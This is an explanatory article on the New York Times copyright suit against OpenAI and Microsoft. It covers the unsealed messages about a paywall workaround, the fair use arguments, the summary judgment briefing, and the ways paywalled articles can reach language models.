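# The unsealed OpenAI documents on the New York Times paywall and what they mean for fair use

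## The lawsuit, the unsealing and the claim about fair use

The New York Times is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and financial backer, for copying millions of newspaper articles to build AI products. The case is part of a group of copyright suits before Judge Sidney Stein in the federal trial court in Manhattan. On September 17, 2026, a sealed memorandum from the case became public. Lawyers for the Times and several other news publishers had written it to persuade Stein, and it contains internal messages from both companies. In one, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive", as Katz reported in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (2026). Another concerns getting around the Times's paywall, which limits its articles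 to subscribers or to a set number of free views. This account of the memorandum relies on press reports, not the document itself.

On September 21 the trade publication Digiday ran Davies and Guaglione's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (2026). Fair use is the US defense that permits some unlicensed copying, and OpenAI's answer to the Times rests mainly on it. Davies and Guaglione wrote that the unsealed material could encourage more suits against AI companies and put publishers in a stronger position in licensing talks. Read together with the headline, the claim is a chain of six steps:

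1. OpenAI staff actually got past the Times's paywall, and did not merely discuss it.
2. Articles obtained that way went into the training of a model or into ChatGPT's answers.
3. Getting past the paywall broke the law, or was at least wrongful.
4. The way OpenAI obtained its copies counts against it when a court weighs fair use.
5. With that added to the rest of the evidence, the fair use defense fails or becomes much weaker.
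6. AI companies then pay publishers more for licenses.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. OpenAI could have discussed a workaround and never used it, or used it for something other than training. The fair use defense could also weaken for reasons unrelated to the paywall. If people turn to chatbots instead of news sites, the market for news suffers no matter how OpenAI got the articles.

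The word "eviscerates" refers to that second possibility. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which an AI system drafted and human editors revised, attributes it to Alan Chapell, the founder of a privacy and technology consultancy. Chapell told Digiday that the apparent admission in Turley's message that the products are substitutes would be "difficult to walk back" and "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". He said the paywall would be a more serious problem for OpenAI if there were evidence of deliberate circumvention, meaning bypassing a technical barrier without the copyright owner's authority. Another lawyer told Digiday that the documents were damaging but not a complete game-changer. The prediction that publishers would gain leverage in licensing also depended on the Times winning, so the headline is considerably stronger than the opinions reported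 in the article.

### Five suits and many publishers

OpenAI and the Times were in talks during 2023. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the talks were in good faith and that it learned of the suit on December 27, 2023, by reading the Times. The complaint, as quoted in Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026), accused OpenAI and Microsoft of "unlawful use of The Times's work to create artificial intelligence products". The Times also alleged that the chatbots reproduced its articles verbatim and attributed false information to it. One attachment, Exhibit J, gave more than 100 pages of examples. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, OpenAI replied that the Times had paid someone to exploit a bug with deceptive prompts. The Times called this "as irrelevant as it is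 false" and said it had simply prompted ChatGPT with the opening words or sentences of its articles.

Other publishers sued after the Times did, and book authors were already in court through the Authors Guild's September 2023 suit against OpenAI. Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al* records that on April 3, 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a panel of federal judges that groups related cases, sent the pretrial work in the OpenAI suits to New York. Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence. Lawyers call the book authors the "Class" group and call the Times and the publishers in four other suits the "News" group, or News Plaintiffs.

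Press accounts give different numbers of plaintiffs, mostly because they count different things. The caption of OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) lists five case numbers for the news suits, and PPC Land, a site that covers digital marketing, names the publications that sued.

| Suit | Titles | Year begun |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times Company | The New York Times | 2023 |
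| Daily News Plaintiffs | Chicago Tribune, Denver Post, Mercury News, New York Daily News, Orange County Register, Orlando Sentinel, Pioneer Press, Sun-Sentinel | 2024 |
| The Intercept | The Intercept | 2024 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Mother Jones, Reveal | 2024 |
| Ziff Davis | More than 45 properties, among them CNET, PCMag, IGN and Mashable | 2025 |

"Five news organizations" is therefore a count of suits. Counting each Daily News paper separately gives twelve publishers. Hendrix's "dozen" instead refers to the lawsuits that the panel combined in 2025, including the authors' cases. Abu-Fadel mentions more than a dozen publisher cases involving OpenAI, which must include suits beyond these five.

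According to OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, but their own experts contend that only 6.3 million of these were used in training. The Times alone asserts rights in 6,030,928 articles, published between 1928 and 2024.

### What Stein decided in 2025

On March 26, 2025, Stein ruled on the defendants' first attempt to have claims dismissed, and gave reasons in an opinion on April 4. The rulings covered three of the suits, brought by the Times, the Daily News papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting. At that stage a judge asks only whether the complaint, if true, describes a legal wrong.

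The central claim is direct infringement, meaning that OpenAI and Microsoft themselves copied the articles. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright suits, pointed out that the defendants asked Stein to dismiss only the part of this claim about copying more than three years before the suits, which OpenAI said was too old to sue over. Stein refused because OpenAI had not shown that the Times discovered the copying, or should have discovered it, before December 27, 2020. He also let the contributory infringement claims proceed. Those claims are that the companies are responsible for infringement by people who use their products, and Stein found that the publishers' many examples of copied output made such infringement plausible. The Daily News papers kept their trademark dilution claims.

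Stein permanently dismissed the claims of unfair competition by misappropriation, along with a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting about abridgments of its articles. The Daily News papers and the Center kept a claim under Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that OpenAI had intentionally stripped copyright notices, bylines and similar information from their articles. Stein dismissed the Times's version of this claim, apparently because it was less specific, but let the Times try again.

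In these rulings, Stein did not decide anything about fair use, and none of the claims he allowed or dismissed rests on Section 1201, the neighboring part of the same act, which prohibits circumvention. In the Times's case, then, evidence about the paywall matters mainly to the argument over fair use. Later, in December 2025, Stein dismissed a Ziff Davis claim about robots.txt, the text file that lists which pages of a website automated crawlers should not fetch.

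OpenAI describes the sequence as a steady narrowing of the case and counts two orders of August 6, 2026 as further dismissals. PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026) reports that one of them denied the Times permission to add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft. The case has narrowed, but the most important claim, that training on the articles infringed copyright, has been in it from the start and remains.

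### Fair use and who has to prove it

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, with some exceptions. It protects the way an article is written, not the facts it reports. A plaintiff must show that it owns the work and that the defendant copied protected material. Training a language model involves copying the training text, so much of the case depends on whether the law excuses that copying.

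Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four statutory factors. One is the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character. The News Plaintiffs argue that training on articles and answering questions from them serve the same purpose as the articles themselves, which is to bring news to readers. OpenAI calls its models "non-expressive analytical uses" of the text. Another factor is the nature of the work, and factual writing gets weaker protection than fiction. On this factor, OpenAI has singled out some of the driest items in the Times's archive, including sports results from July 13, 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics.

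Another factor is how much of the work was copied. The publishers say the defendants copied whole articles, and OpenAI answers that its models almost never reproduce them. The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work, which includes both lost readers and lost licensing fees. A court weighs all four factors together, and no single one decides the matter.

Fair use is an affirmative defense, so the party relying on it has to prove it. The News Plaintiffs press this point hardest on market harm in the opposition they filed on October 23, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers, goes further and says the defendants must prove that there was no harm to the market for the specific works. Both have an interest in placing a heavy burden on the defendants.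 Still, who bears the burden matters a great deal when the evidence is inconclusive, because that party loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden also helps explain the interest in Turley's message, since OpenAI has to persuade a court that its products do not replace news, and Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that they largely do.

### What summary judgment can settle

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the News Plaintiffs each asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can grant when the parties do not genuinely dispute any fact that could change the result. Judge Stein must consider each request separately and read the evidence in the light most favorable to the side opposing it, so he can deny all of them and send the case to trial.

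OpenAI asked Stein to rule that fair use covers both training its models and ChatGPT's Browse feature, which fetches current web pages to answer a question (a technique called retrieval). It also asked for judgment on the Section 1202 claim. Microsoft asked for judgment on every claim against it in the Times and Daily News suits. The publishers want the court to find liability and reject the fair use defense. Their 92-page brief divides the copying into five stages: acquiring the articles, training on them, retrieval, outputs, and a fifth that is entirely redacted.

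The publishers left some of the dispute out of their own motion. They seek judgment on retrieval and outputs against Microsoft only, because their request for sanctions against OpenAI over evidence is still pending. In that request, made in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT conversations. They also say, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, that the company concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work. The publishers' motion also asks for judgment only on articles that closely match text in the defendants' possession, leaving the rest to a jury. For the Times and the Daily News papers, 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words.

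Some of the facts are hardly in dispute. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of regurgitation (output that repeats an article word for word), or 0.00012 percent. By OpenAI's account, the experts for the Times and the Daily News papers arrived at 0.00011 percent. The argument is over what those numbers mean for fair use, which a judge can decide, so Stein does not need a jury to choose between them.

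In its brief of October 23, OpenAI says that it did not bypass paywalls and that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers point to an internal message about getting around a paywall. A judge deciding summary judgment is not supposed to choose which account to believe. If the conflict is real and could change the outcome on fair use, the message may keep OpenAI from winning before trial, but the publishers would not win at that stage either. A trial would be a worse result for OpenAI than the ruling it asked for, but it would not eviscerate the company's fair use defense.

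### How the messages became public

Internal messages reach the other side through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each party must hand over relevant documents. Discovery in this case has been unusually contentious. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million conversations, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld the order over the company's objection that it invaded users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce portions of its president's journal and 88 million output logs from before the company had a filter against regurgitation.

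The public does not automatically see any of this. A protective order lets the parties treat business secrets as confidential. When a lawyer wants to use such material in a brief, they usually file the full text under seal and put a version with passages blacked out on the public docket. OpenAI (2025) followed these steps when it asked to "provisionally file under seal" part of an objection in the Times's case. The judge decides whether the material stays sealed, because American courts presume that the public may read what a judge relies on.

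Wang has not always accepted claims of secrecy. In July 2025 OpenAI asked to seal what it called "highly sensitive technological markers that pose data security threats". Wang denied that request and the publishers' sealing request, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025). A year later OpenAI argued for sealing parts of a proposed new complaint by the Times, citing contract prices with Microsoft, internal project dashboards and details of its models.

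Stein signed an agreed order on redactions in the summary judgment briefs on September 4, the day the motions were due, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues stipulated sealing order as briefing for summary judgment commences* (2026). The publishers' brief of that day redacted Microsoft's figures on how much less often people click through to news sites from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine. By September 21 Davies and Guaglione could publish the figures, which showed drops of 83 to 93 percent for the Times and Daily News domains. It appears from the dates and figures that the memorandum of September 17 restored passages redacted in the first public version, probably under the agreed procedure rather than after a dispute in court.

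A court can unseal a brief without endorsing it. Stein has made no finding about what the messages mean, and the publishers' lawyers chose which lines to quote. Much of the record remains sealed. On September 29, Bloomberg Industry Group, a legal and business publisher, asked to join the case only to seek the unsealing of the redacted parts of the proposed complaint and its exhibits, and to be heard on what stays sealed in the summary judgment record. The News Plaintiffs did not object, but Microsoft opposed the request. The main motion on which summary judgment exhibits should stay sealed is not due until January 13, 2027, so more messages, or context for these, may still become public.

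### The Times as a party and a newspaper

The Times is the lead plaintiff in this lawsuit, so its coverage of the case should be read with caution. It discloses the suit in its stories about OpenAI, usually in a sentence in brackets. OpenAI accepts that such disclosures are common but objects to how prominent the Times makes them. It also complains that the Times barely covered two June 2025 rulings in which California judges found AI training to be fair use. OpenAI's own page on the litigation deserves the same caution, because OpenAI is the defendant and chose which events to include.

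Other outlets have a stake too. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, is a plaintiff. Axios discloses a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI at the end of its article *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*.

### The timetable and where the case stands

The parties filed their motions on September 4, a day after the US Justice Department filed in support of OpenAI. OpenAI then told the court that the plaintiffs' lawyers had paid for a key study without disclosing it, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study after an October 6 order. The parties opposed one another's motions on October 23, the publishers in a 76-page brief and OpenAI in a 37-page one. Replies were due on November 6, according to the schedule in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

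That same day Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs from outsiders. OpenAI had already published excerpts from 20 that supported it. Rijo (2026) observed in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the company's post mentioned none of the briefs on the publishers' side. The post also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither party. The foundation thinks that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Stein could divide the case in a similar way.

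Both defendants have asked to argue their motions in person, but according to the latest reports Stein had not set a hearing date. On November 11 Hendrix wrote that the judge would take up the fair use question soon. Axios expected the court to decide within months of the September filings whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027.

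## What the unsealed documents say about the paywall

The press has quoted only one exchange about the paywall from the memorandum. An OpenAI staff member told Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", and Brockman replied, "ah nice." The wording comes from Parekh (2026), in *New revelations in human & AI 'Fair Use' data tug of war*, an issue of an AI industry newsletter. Parekh singled this out from all the unsealed messages as "the one that will travel".

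Parekh did not name the staff member or date the exchange, and quoted nothing before or after the two lines. The dated OpenAI messages in the newsletter run from 2020 to February 2024. Parekh described a 2020 memo by Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as "going back furthest", which suggests Brockman's exchange was in 2020 or later. The Times has had a paywall since 2011, before OpenAI existed, so the mention of it does not narrow the date.

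The date of a message about the paywall matters because OpenAI used news articles for different purposes at different times. A message sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 could have been about collecting training text, but was very unlikely to be about the Browse feature, which came later. A message from 2023 or later could have been about either, or neither.

The word "hack" is ambiguous. In the software industry it can mean any clever or improvised shortcut, such as clearing a browser's cookies to reset a website's count of free articles, or writing a program that collects articles by the thousand. Whoever wrote that line to Brockman could have wanted to read a single article or to build a dataset.

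### What the exchange is evidence of

The exchange is good evidence that people at OpenAI, including its president, knew that the Times restricted access to its articles. Brockman didn't object or ask about permission in his reply, which suggests a relaxed attitude. Someone at OpenAI also probably got past the paywall at least once, since people usually try a trick before they recommend it.

None of this connects the workaround to a model, so the publishers would need other records to argue that OpenAI trained on articles it took from behind the paywall.

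| Question | What the exchange supports | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone at OpenAI use the workaround? | Probably, at least once | The rest of the conversation, or testimony from the staff member |
| Did OpenAI collect training text with it? | Nothing either way | The code and logs of OpenAI's web crawlers |
| How many articles did OpenAI get this way? | Nothing | A comparison of OpenAI's datasets with the text that only subscribers could read |
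| Which model or product did they go into? | Nothing | The date of the exchange and the contents of each model's training data |
| Did Brockman approve the method for company use? | He liked it, but gave no instruction | Later messages, or his testimony |

The publishers may already have some of these records. The portions of Brockman's journal that OpenAI had to hand over could also help, but no press report connects the journal to the paywall.

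An AFP report published by Deccan Chronicle, *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft* (2026), puts the number of articles OpenAI scraped at more than 10 million. That total covers articles from all the publishers, however OpenAI obtained them. Some of the publishers' articles were free to read, so the total doesn't show how many came from behind a paywall.

OpenAI described two sources of web text in its September brief. One was a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and makes them publicly available. The other source was new datasets that OpenAI built from "a wide variety of other websites", some of which included news articles. If the workaround had anything to do with training, it was more likely used for the datasets OpenAI built itself, because its staff didn't need to get around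 a paywall to download an archive that Common Crawl had already made. OpenAI also said that it wanted a broad range of text and did not target news or any other category.

The publishers could answer that with Brockman's other messages. Davies and Guaglione quote him writing that OpenAI's models were "excellent at news" and "particularly good at predicting text of news articles". A jury could infer from this that Brockman valued news text and had a reason to want more of it. It is weak evidence of a motive, though, because a model can become good at news by training on free articles.

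### Other references to the paywall

Reporters have not described a second internal message about getting past the paywall. Abu-Fadel wrote only that the filings "raise questions about paywalled material". Most outlets did not lead with the paywall. Katz's headline and the Financial Times headline that Parekh quotes were both about Turley's "existential threat". The New York Times led with the phrase "largest theft of labor", from a debate among Microsoft employees.

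Even Davies and Guaglione, who mention the paywall in their headline, left it out of the five points at the top of their article. Those points cover Turley's remarks on substitution, a Microsoft executive's warning of a "doom loop", Brockman's comments on news, the fall in click-through rates, and testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

The paywall also came up earlier in the case, when the Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers hoped to find people who had used the chatbot to avoid paying for a subscription. The message to Brockman concerns what an employee could do rather than what ChatGPT gives its users, so evidence for one does little to prove the other.

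OpenAI has a fairly good answer to the allegation about users, at least for articles that a model memorized in training. OpenAI reported in its September brief that the longest word-for-word passages found in the conversations were 29 and 43 words, which would not replace a subscription. But these numbers do not cover paraphrases, and someone who gets a full summary of an article may no longer need to read it.

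### OpenAI's answer

In its October 23 brief, OpenAI denied bypassing paywalls. According to PayAuthors' summary, the denial is part of a passage on data collection, in which OpenAI also said that the Common Crawl data was subject to Common Crawl's own policy on robots.txt. In the same passage, OpenAI denied fine-tuning GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a collection of past Times articles prepared for researchers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of text.

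If the denial covers only data collection, it does not contradict the message to Brockman. An employee could have known a workaround for reading the Times even if the company's crawlers did not bypass the paywall. The message would then be embarrassing but unrelated to training. To show a contradiction, the publishers need evidence that OpenAI used the workaround to gather text.

OpenAI says that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, but the publishers' experts contend that it trained on 6.3 million of the publishers' works. Both claims could be true if OpenAI introduced the filter after it had trained some of the models, or if the articles came from copies on other websites. Otherwise, either the filter worked badly or the experts' count is wrong. A judge would want to know which explanation is correct before relying on OpenAI's general account of how it collected its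 data.

Neither OpenAI nor Brockman appears to have explained the exchange in public. On October 30, OpenAI published a general defense of fair use that accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". According to Rijo's list, the 2026 entries on the company's page about the lawsuit cover motions and orders.

Microsoft has been more direct about its own embarrassing documents. Several of the harshest lines came from Brent Hecht, its director of applied science. Parekh reports that Microsoft told the court Hecht was a research academic with no decision-making role, employed "to present divergent and asymmetric perspectives". OpenAI might be able to say something similar about the staff member who mentioned the hack, but not about Brockman, its co-founder and president.

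### Where "eviscerates" came from

According to Abu-Fadel's summary, Alan Chapell used the word about Turley's remark on substitution, although Digiday's headline implies he used it about the paywall. The summary was drafted by AI, so it should be treated with some caution. But it attributes a specific quotation to a named person, and it fits Davies and Guaglione's article, which has Turley's remark at the top.

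Chapell made his comment about the paywall conditional on evidence of deliberate circumvention, which implies he did not think the documents already proved it. The term "paywall violation" leaves out this condition and implies both that OpenAI got past the paywall and that doing so was unlawful. Whether it was unlawful depends on Section 1201, the federal ban on circumvention.

The unnamed lawyer considered the documents damaging but not decisive, since courts have still treated some AI training as transformative. Whether training is transformative depends on what OpenAI did with the articles, so neither an admission about substitution nor a message about a paywall would automatically defeat that argument. Abu-Fadel does not say which courts the lawyer meant, though the California rulings of June 2025 are likely candidates.

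Something similar happened to a quotation from Hecht. In 2023 Hecht wrote that millions of people would soon consider the copying "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions", according to the Times article that Parekh quotes. Hecht was predicting how the public would react, at least in that sentence. AFP, in the first sentence of its report in the Deccan Chronicle, turned this into an allegation by the Times that OpenAI had committed such a theft. The two lines between Brockman and the staff member have even less context, so they are easier to misread.

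### How a judge treats an internal message

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for an opposing party's own statements, including those a company's employees made about matters within the scope of their jobs while they worked there. The publishers can therefore use Brockman's reply against OpenAI without much difficulty.

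The staff member's half of the exchange is slightly harder to admit as evidence. If that person collected data for OpenAI, a message about getting articles from the Times was within the scope of the job. If the person worked on something unrelated and was passing on a reading tip, OpenAI could argue that the message was outside that scope. The publishers could respond that they are offering the message only to show what Brockman knew, which does not require it to be true, or that Brockman adopted the statement when he answered "ah nice". A judge would probably consider the whole exchange in some form. It would be harder to use against Microsoft, since a statement by OpenAI's staff is not automatically Microsoft's own.

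Even if the message is admissible, how much its two lines prove at summary judgment can depend on which side is asking for the ruling, because the judge draws reasonable inferences against that side. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes the two sides' records as barely overlapping, so Judge Stein will have to draw such inferences for many disputed facts.

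When Stein considers OpenAI's motion, he should assume that the workaround existed and that someone used it, since a jury could reasonably conclude both. He does not have to assume that OpenAI used it to take millions of articles. The law allows reasonable inferences but not guesses, and without other evidence, it would be a guess to infer from a two-line chat that the articles ended up in a training dataset. A crawler log showing requests designed to avoid the paywall would make that inference reasonable. So might a dataset containing the full text of articles that the Times had only ever shown to subscribers, if the publishers could rule out other sources for the text.

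On the publishers' motion, Stein must resolve doubts in OpenAI's favor, so he would have to accept that the exchange might have been about reading a single article if the evidence allows that interpretation. A sworn statement saying so from Brockman or the staff member would help OpenAI a great deal. The publishers would have to show that no reasonable jury could believe that explanation.

The missing context could help either side. When one party introduces part of a conversation, the rules of evidence let the other insist that the court also consider any remaining part needed for fairness. The messages right after "ah nice" might show the staff member describing a crawler, or the two discussing the article they had just read. Stein may already have these messages. PPC Land reports that redactions cover much of what each side regards as its strongest material.

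If Stein decides that how OpenAI got its copies doesn't affect whether training was fair use, he can rule on training without deciding what the staff member meant.

The exchange might matter more to OpenAI's claim of an implied license, which is permission that a court infers from how someone behaves. In its September brief, OpenAI said that the publishers had given it such a license to use their articles in Browse. According to PayAuthors, the publishers answer that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. An employee looking for a way around the paywall plainly knew that the Times did not make all its articles freely available. That would be awkward for OpenAI's claim to have had the Times's permission if the exchange was about Browse, but it would add little if the exchange was about training or someone's own reading.

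Internal messages can also increase the amount a defendant has to pay. The publishers can win without proving what Brockman knew, because a company can infringe copyright without intending to. But statutory damages, which a plaintiff can collect without proving a loss, are normally limited to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was willful. This is why the two sides have fought over other messages, in which OpenAI and its lawyers discussed the deletion of pirated data. If those messages show that OpenAI knowingly broke the law, they could expose it to billions of dollars in damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). At a hearing in January, Stein said that attorney-client privilege might protect the messages, though he also told OpenAI that its changes of position were "not a good look".

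Privilege is unlikely to protect the exchange with Brockman, since neither line asks for or gives legal advice. But the exchange is still fairly weak evidence of willfulness, because someone can know that a newspaper has a paywall without knowing that it is illegal to train a model on its articles, and OpenAI maintains that the training was lawful. The publishers could argue that someone who works around a barrier at least suspects that the owner would object. Juries usually decide a defendant's state of mind, so this argument would probably have to wait for a trial.

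## How paywalled articles can reach a language model

An article behind a paywall can end up in a model's training data or a chatbot's answer even if the AI company never bypassed the paywall. Someone else may have copied the article first, or, depending on how the paywall works, the newspaper's website may have sent the full text to any computer that requested the page.

### How paywalls work

A hard paywall shows non-subscribers at most a headline and a few opening lines. A metered paywall lets each reader open some articles before subscribing. The New York Times (2026) says in its amended complaint that its website was free when it launched in 1996 and that the paper added a metered paywall in 2011. Registered users can generally still read a limited number of articles without paying. An article can therefore be open to one reader and closed to another on the same day, and many articles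 now behind the paywall were free when they first appeared.

Paywalls also differ in whether the full article reaches a non-subscriber's computer. When someone opens a web page, their browser requests it from the publisher's server. Some publishers have the server check for a subscription first and send only the opening to readers without one. Others have it send everyone the whole article, along with a script that hides most of the text from non-subscribers. Both kinds look much the same on the screen.

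Programs that collect web pages often save the file without running its scripts, so a paywall that depends on a script may have no effect on them. Metered paywalls have a related weakness, since a website can count visits only from readers it recognizes.

Publishers also make deliberate exceptions to their paywalls. The Times lets search engines read and index its articles on the understanding that the search engines will send readers to its site. It says it has never allowed anyone to use its articles for generative AI.

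### Archives and collections of links

Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose archive OpenAI used for training, collects pages with a crawler called CCBot. According to PPC Land, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025 that the archive contained millions of paywalled articles. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes Reisner's charge that Common Crawl had "opened a back door for AI companies". According to Reisner, CCBot can collect these articles because many news sites send the full text and then hide it with a script, which CCBot never runs.

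Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that CCBot does not log in to websites, go behind paywalls or use any method designed to evade access restrictions.

Reisner and Skrenta may agree about what the crawler does. If a server sends the whole article to anyone who requests the page, CCBot can collect it without logging in or disguising itself. They would then disagree only about whether a script that hides text is a barrier the crawler got past or just an instruction to browsers about what to display. In either case, OpenAI bypassed nothing by downloading the archive, though it may have known that the archive contained articles meant for subscribers.

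In July 2023, the Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles. According to PPC Land, a Times spokesperson said in November 2023 that Common Crawl had complied, but in 2025, after hearing Reisner's findings, said it had deleted only "the majority" of the articles. Skrenta says Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publishing them without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the pages out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove an article is gone. The request also came too late to affect GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released.

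OpenAI built WebText, the dataset for its 2019 model GPT-2, from the text of 45 million links that people had posted on Reddit, rather than from a general archive. It expected pages that people chose to share to be better written than average. Its researchers reported extracting the text with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, which some of the publishers' complaints cite.

An extractor finds the main block of prose in the file the server sent and discards menus, advertisements and code. It can recover the full article even if a human visitor would have seen only the opening, provided the server sent the whole text. OpenAI itself obtained the text for WebText, so whether it bypassed anything depends on what the Times's server sent in response to an ordinary request, and on whether OpenAI's program made one.

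In its September brief, OpenAI answers the Section 1202 claim by saying that its extraction scripts were meant to find usable language, not to remove bylines or copyright notices. Text is harder to trace to its source once its byline and copyright notice are gone.

Both Common Crawl and a collection of links can also pick up Times articles from other websites. Readers repost articles on blogs and forums, and the Times supplies articles to other newspapers. *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), for example, is a Times report on this lawsuit published in the Philadelphia Inquirer. A blocklist of only the publishers' own domains, like the one OpenAI says it used, would miss such copies.

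### Crawlers, search indexes and licenses

In August 2023, OpenAI announced GPTBot, a crawler that gathers training text. OpenAI said in the crawler's documentation at the time that it filtered out paywalled sources. It later said on a help page that it did not seek out information behind paywalls.

These statements help OpenAI but leave much unanswered. OpenAI made the one about GPTBot after it had built the datasets for GPT-3 and GPT-4. It is also unclear whether a site with a meter "requires" paywall access, since anyone can read some of its articles free. On its page about the lawsuit, OpenAI says its models are trained on "publicly available data", which could mean text that anyone may read or text that a server will send to anyone.

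If a server withholds the text, a crawler needs a subscriber's login or must make the server treat it as a visitor entitled to the article. An AI company that disguised its crawler to get the text would itself be bypassing the barrier. The message to Greg Brockman about a "hack" would be most damaging if it described a method like this, but nothing published so far shows that it did.

Text can also come from a search engine's index. Microsoft's crawler visits news sites to build the index for Bing, and the New York Times allows this, so the crawler does not need to bypass the paywall. The Times alleges that Microsoft and OpenAI then used copies stored in the index to write chatbot answers, a use it had never agreed to.

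OpenAI says it received very little text through ChatGPT's Browse feature. According to its brief, more than 96 percent of the copies that the publishers attribute to Browse were Bing search results with a short snippet of the page. OpenAI used the snippets to decide which results were relevant and did not request those articles from the publishers' sites. But the percentage doesn't show how many full articles make up the rest.

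Publishers can also license their articles to AI companies, typically letting them train on a news feed or archive for a fee. The Associated Press (AP) made the first such deal with OpenAI in 2023, according to AP writers O'Brien and Noveck (2026) in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. A model may therefore have been trained legitimately on paywalled articles from some newspapers.

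### Articles that arrive during a conversation

Browse, which OpenAI introduced in early 2023, turns the user's question into a search query and adds context such as the date. In OpenAI's example, when a user asks when MoMA opens today, Browse searches for the New York museum's hours on that date. It then requests the pages that look promising and passes relevant excerpts to the model, which can use them to write the answer without the text entering any training dataset.

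OpenAI's computers request the article, so the publisher can refuse to send it. Browse identifies itself to websites as "ChatGPT-User", and OpenAI published the internet addresses that Browse uses. A publisher can use robots.txt to request that Browse not visit its site, or set its server to reject Browse's requests, which OpenAI calls a hard block. By OpenAI's account, the Times waited nearly a year to block ChatGPT-User and added a hard block in April 2024. Until then, the Times's server may have been answering these requests. The paywall would determine whether the server sent whole articles or only their openings.

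OpenAI switched Browse off on July 3, 2023, explaining that the feature might display the full text of a page if a user asked for it and that the company wanted to do right by content owners. Press coverage linked the decision to people using ChatGPT to read paywalled articles. Browse returned that September. The episode shows that OpenAI knew in 2023 that Browse could give users too much of an article. It doesn't show how Browse obtained the text, and it doesn't directly concern training.

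An article's date can help distinguish retrieval from training. The Times's complaint includes a long passage that Microsoft's Bing Chat reproduced from an October 2023 article about what Hamas knew of Israel's military. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-4 Turbo, was trained on data only up to April 2023, so the passage must have come from retrieval. When another user complained of being "paywalled out" of "Snow Fall", a 2012 Times article about an avalanche, ChatGPT supplied its opening paragraphs. The Times attributes this to memorization, meaning the model had stored the text during training. If so, ChatGPT helped the user get around the paywall without requesting anything from the Times's website.

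AI browsers, such as OpenAI's Atlas, released in October 2025, have a built-in assistant that can read the page a user has open. If a subscriber has logged in, the server sends the whole article to that person's browser, and the assistant can summarize it. The subscriber hasn't bypassed the paywall, although the subscription terms may forbid giving the text to an AI company. If the user has no subscription but the page contains hidden text, the assistant may be able to read it. The publisher may be unable to tell the browser's request from an ordinary reader's, so blocking ChatGPT-User doesn't help.

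Finally, a reader can copy an article from the publisher's site and paste it into ChatGPT, so OpenAI receives the text without visiting the site. OpenAI may use consumer conversations for training unless the user opts out, so the pasted article could reach a later model.

The evidence of how an article arrived is in different places for each of these routes.

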